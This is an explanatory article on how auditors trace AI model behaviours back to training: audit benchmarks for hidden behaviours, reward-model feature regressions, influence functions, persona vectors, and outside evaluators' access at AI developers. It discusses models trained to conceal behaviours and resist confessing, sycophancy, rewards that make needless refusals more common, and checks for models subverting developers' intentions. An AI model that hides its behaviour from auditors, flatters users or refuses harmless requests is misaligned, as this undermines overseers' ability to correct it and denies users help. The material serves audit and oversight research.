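| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
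| Chat, plus starting the model's reply for it, with many prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus sampling the user's next message, with many prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus continuing raw text, with many prompts | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, another model wrote a varied set of prompts and the investigator read all the results. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques worked no better than ordinary chat, so the variety of prompts seems to matter more than the choice of technique.

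Tools that look inside the model helped less. They raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on average with the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate clues in a separate test and still not help the investigator, which sometimes ignored the clues or couldn't distinguish them from noise.

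Models trained on documents about their own behaviour were much easier to audit. Having them continue raw text exposed the behaviour in 83% to 87% of investigations, probably because they tend to write more such documents. The original blind audit also used a document-trained model, so its three successes out of four may overstate how well auditing works. Behaviour learned from a reward is more like behaviour learned from example conversations, because in both cases the model never sees a description of the behaviour.

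The benchmark task is also easier than tracing a cause, because the investigator had to name only the behaviour, not the training that produced it. With ten guesses, it could also be right by chance. An auditor who learns that a model flatters people still has to find out whether the flattery came from a reward based on thumbs-up ratings, a dataset used to train warmth, or something else.

### Which features a reward model scores highly

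With access to the reward model, an auditor can look for the cause directly. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used a regression for this. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each answer in a set of human comparisons for 19 features. Two were the intended ones, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were features that a reward model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence and a positive tone. They then fitted

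r(x, y) = a(x) + b₁f₁(y) + b₂f₂(y) + … + error

where r is the reward, a(x) is a baseline for each prompt, and each f is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient b estimates how many points the feature adds when all the other labelled features stay the same.

Here is an invented case. An auditor suspects that a reward model favours confident answers, and collects 100 answers to one question.

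| Answer | Number | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 40 | 1.6 |
| Correct and hedged | 10 | 1.0 |
| Wrong and confident | 10 | 0.6 |
| Wrong and hedged | 40 | 0.0 |

Confident answers have an average reward of 1.4 and hedged ones 0.2, but part of this 1.2-point gap arises because most of the confident answers are also correct. The regression separates the two effects and attributes 1.0 point to correctness and 0.6 to confidence. If the KL coefficient β is 0.25, training that reached the theoretical optimum would multiply the odds of a confident answer against an equally correct hedged one by exp(0.6/0.25), or about 11.

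If the auditor had labelled only correctness, the regression would have attributed 1.36 points to it, and the preference for confidence would have gone undetected. The method can detect only preferences for features that someone has labelled. Revel and colleagues concede that they have no systematic way to choose which features to label, and that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

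Their own data came from an open reward model with 435 million parameters, before and after its developers added 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness to its training. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the one for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. By these estimates, an eloquent harmful answer would have scored 2.25 points higher than a plain harmless one before the added training, and 1.28 points lower afterwards. The added training also increased the reward for refusing, separately from harmlessness. An auditor investigating needless refusals should look for such an increase, because a refusal then earns extra points even when a helpful answer would be just as harmless.

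The trained reward model's preference still differed from the human choice in 26% of the comparisons, possibly in part because the human choices were noisy. Where the reward model did not match the human choice either before or after the new training, GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched it only 34% of the time. Across all pairs, GPT-4 Turbo rated the two answers as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness 73% of the time.

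A regression shows only correlation, so Revel and colleagues also had a small language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while preserving the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewrite made the preferred answer less positive, the odds that the reward model would newly disagree with the humans rose by 13%. This effect is small, but changing the text and scoring it again gives stronger evidence than comparing answers that already differ in many ways.

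When training mixes several rewards, the auditor would run the regression separately for each reward and look for the reward whose regression gives a large coefficient on the unexplained trait. OpenAI in effect ran this regression with a single feature when it compared scores for answers with and without creature words.

### From a behaviour back to training examples

A regression on reward scores can't explain a behaviour that appears on prompts where the reward never applied. For that, the auditor needs to know how training on one example changes the model's answer to a different prompt. Pruthi and colleagues proposed a simple estimate in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). Let z be a training example, q the behaviour to explain, such as an unprompted mention of a goblin, and η the size of a training step. A step that makes z more likely moves the parameters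 along the gradient of log p(z), so

change in log p(q) ≈ η · ∇log p(q) · ∇log p(z)

If the gradients for a training example z and a behaviour q point in similar directions, training on z also makes q more likely. Adding up this similarity for each example across saved checkpoints ranks the examples by how much they contributed to q.

In reinforcement learning, z is an answer that the model wrote, and the step is multiplied by the answer's normalised score. Because GRPO divides the whole weighted sum by one number, the estimate can be split up by reward. The share of reward k is

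η · w_k · (r_k − average r_k)/σ · ∇log p(q) · ∇log p(z)

where w_k is its weight and σ the spread of total scores in the group. Summed over a run, these shares would estimate how much each reward contributed to the goblins in ordinary conversations. The split ignores the limits that training software places on large updates, and an auditor could calculate it only if the developer had kept the answers, the separate reward scores and several saved versions of the model.

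Grosse and colleagues applied a related but more elaborate method to models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In larger models, the most influential examples resembled the answer more in theme than in wording. But the estimated influence dropped to almost nothing when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases, which suggests that these methods can be sensitive to details a human reader would consider unimportant. A high ranking is a reason to suspect an example, but confirming its effect requires a control run trained without it.

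### Directions that track a trait

Calculating gradients for every example takes a lot of compute. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found a signal that takes less. They gave a model pairs of opposite instructions, such as to flatter the user and to be candid, and recorded its internal activity as it answered the same questions under each. The difference between the average activity under the two instructions is a direction, or persona vector, for sycophancy. They also made vectors for malice and for hallucination (making things up).

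They then fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on a variety of datasets, some with subtle errors in mathematics or medicine. The further a model's activity had moved along a trait's vector, the more of that trait the model tended to show, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. An auditor with several saved versions of a model could use this to find the stage of training at which sycophancy began to rise, which would narrow down the rewards and datasets that could have caused it.

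The same vectors can screen data before training. For each prompt in a dataset, the developer compares the supplied answer with the one the model would have written. If the supplied answers lie further along the sycophancy vector than the model's own, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic. Applied to a large set of real chatbot conversations, the method picked out examples that a language model judging the text had missed. For example, romantic role-play raised sycophancy, and confident answers to vague questions raised hallucination.

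This kind of screening could have been useful for the warm ShareGPT rewrites, where nobody knows whether the rewriting model added agreement along with the empathy. It could also be applied to rewards. If high-scoring answers lie further along the sycophancy vector than low-scoring answers to the same prompts, the covariance rule predicts that training on the reward will increase sycophancy.

The vectors come from answers written under instructions to show a trait, so they may partly capture an exaggerated tone that accompanies the trait in those answers. Activity can also shift for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Honesty steering gave poor results in AuditBench, which suggests that a direction with a plausible label may be of little use to an investigator.

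### What outside assessors may examine

All the methods for tracing a behaviour to its cause in training need reward scores, training data or weights, which commercial developers rarely share. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each let in outside assessors, on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. That should let them ask about the rewards in a training run, if Anthropic's risk teams can see those rewards too. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can remove information in categories fixed in advance, such as model architecture.

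Publishing a reward mixture would be harder, because Anthropic counts training information as commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an early indication of what to expect, although it was about the speed of AI research and not about rewards. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they rested partly on redacted material.

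Of the four assessors named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research has the subject closest to reward mixtures. It will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) include selected training checkpoints, relevant training data and "training intervention records". They don't list reward signals or weights, though it is hard to see how anyone could judge a training incentive without them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work at OpenAI for four months, and that Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work.

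METR is assigned to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample from checkpoints and read answers the model wrote during training. If those answers come with separate scores for each reward, METR could run the feature regression on them, but it is unclear from the quoted terms whether they do. Goodfire will study model internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

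Transluce has narrower access. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, including those for deception and manipulation. They can read many transcripts from past training runs, but OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, and they can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Transluce says this isn't comparable to employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports wider criticism that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised.

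These arrangements are still better than testing a model just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version miss problems that arise earlier in development. Side objectives are a good example, because testers can see the habit in the final version but not the reward behind it. However, the assessors are mainly concerned with dangerous misalignment, and an assessor looking for sabotage has little reason to check whether a length penalty has removed caveats or a style reward has made refusals more common.

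System cards are even less useful. The one for o3 and o4-mini describes the training data only as diverse and drawn from the public internet, partners, users, and human trainers and researchers. A reader can't tell which answers OpenAI rewarded or how it weighted the rewards. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that rates developers' openness, gave OpenAI zero for disclosing how it acquires data. The most specific facts about OpenAI's rewards, the thumbs signal and the Nerdy personality, came out after something had gone wrong.

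### Comparing one version with the next

Anyone can give the same prompts to two successive versions of a model and count the differences. If the developer announced a product change at around the time the behaviour changed, the two may be connected. The pattern across settings can also suggest a cause. A habit concentrated under one personality, as the goblins were, points to training done under that personality's instructions.

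Detecting a change in a rare habit takes many answers. If "goblin" had appeared in one answer per 1,000 before its 175% rise, an outsider would have needed about 9,600 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. An outsider could afford that many short answers, but would have to already suspect a change in the use of that word and test the old version before the developer withdrew it.

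Successive versions usually differ in many ways at once, as Grok 4.1 and its predecessor did, so a comparison rarely identifies the cause. With open weights, an outsider can do much more. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who could recover what some document-trained models had learned with simple interpretability tools. When a developer publishes the model from both before and after reinforcement learning, as the makers of Olmo 3 did, an outsider can even estimate what the training rewarded. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives

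β · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) = R(x, y) − c(x)

where π is the later model, π₀ the earlier one, and c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. The outsider can calculate the logarithm for any answer and use it in place of the reward in the feature regression, where the baseline for each prompt absorbs c(x). Since β is usually unknown, the coefficients have meaning only relative to one another, for instance that a confident tone was worth 0.6 times as much as a correct answer.

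Real training stops short of the optimum, and training on one prompt also changes responses to others. The result therefore describes what the whole run made more likely, which may differ from what the developer chose to reward. It also recovers only the combined reward, so if a reward model and a thumbs-up signal both favoured confidence, their effects would appear as a single coefficient, and separating them would still require the developer's records.
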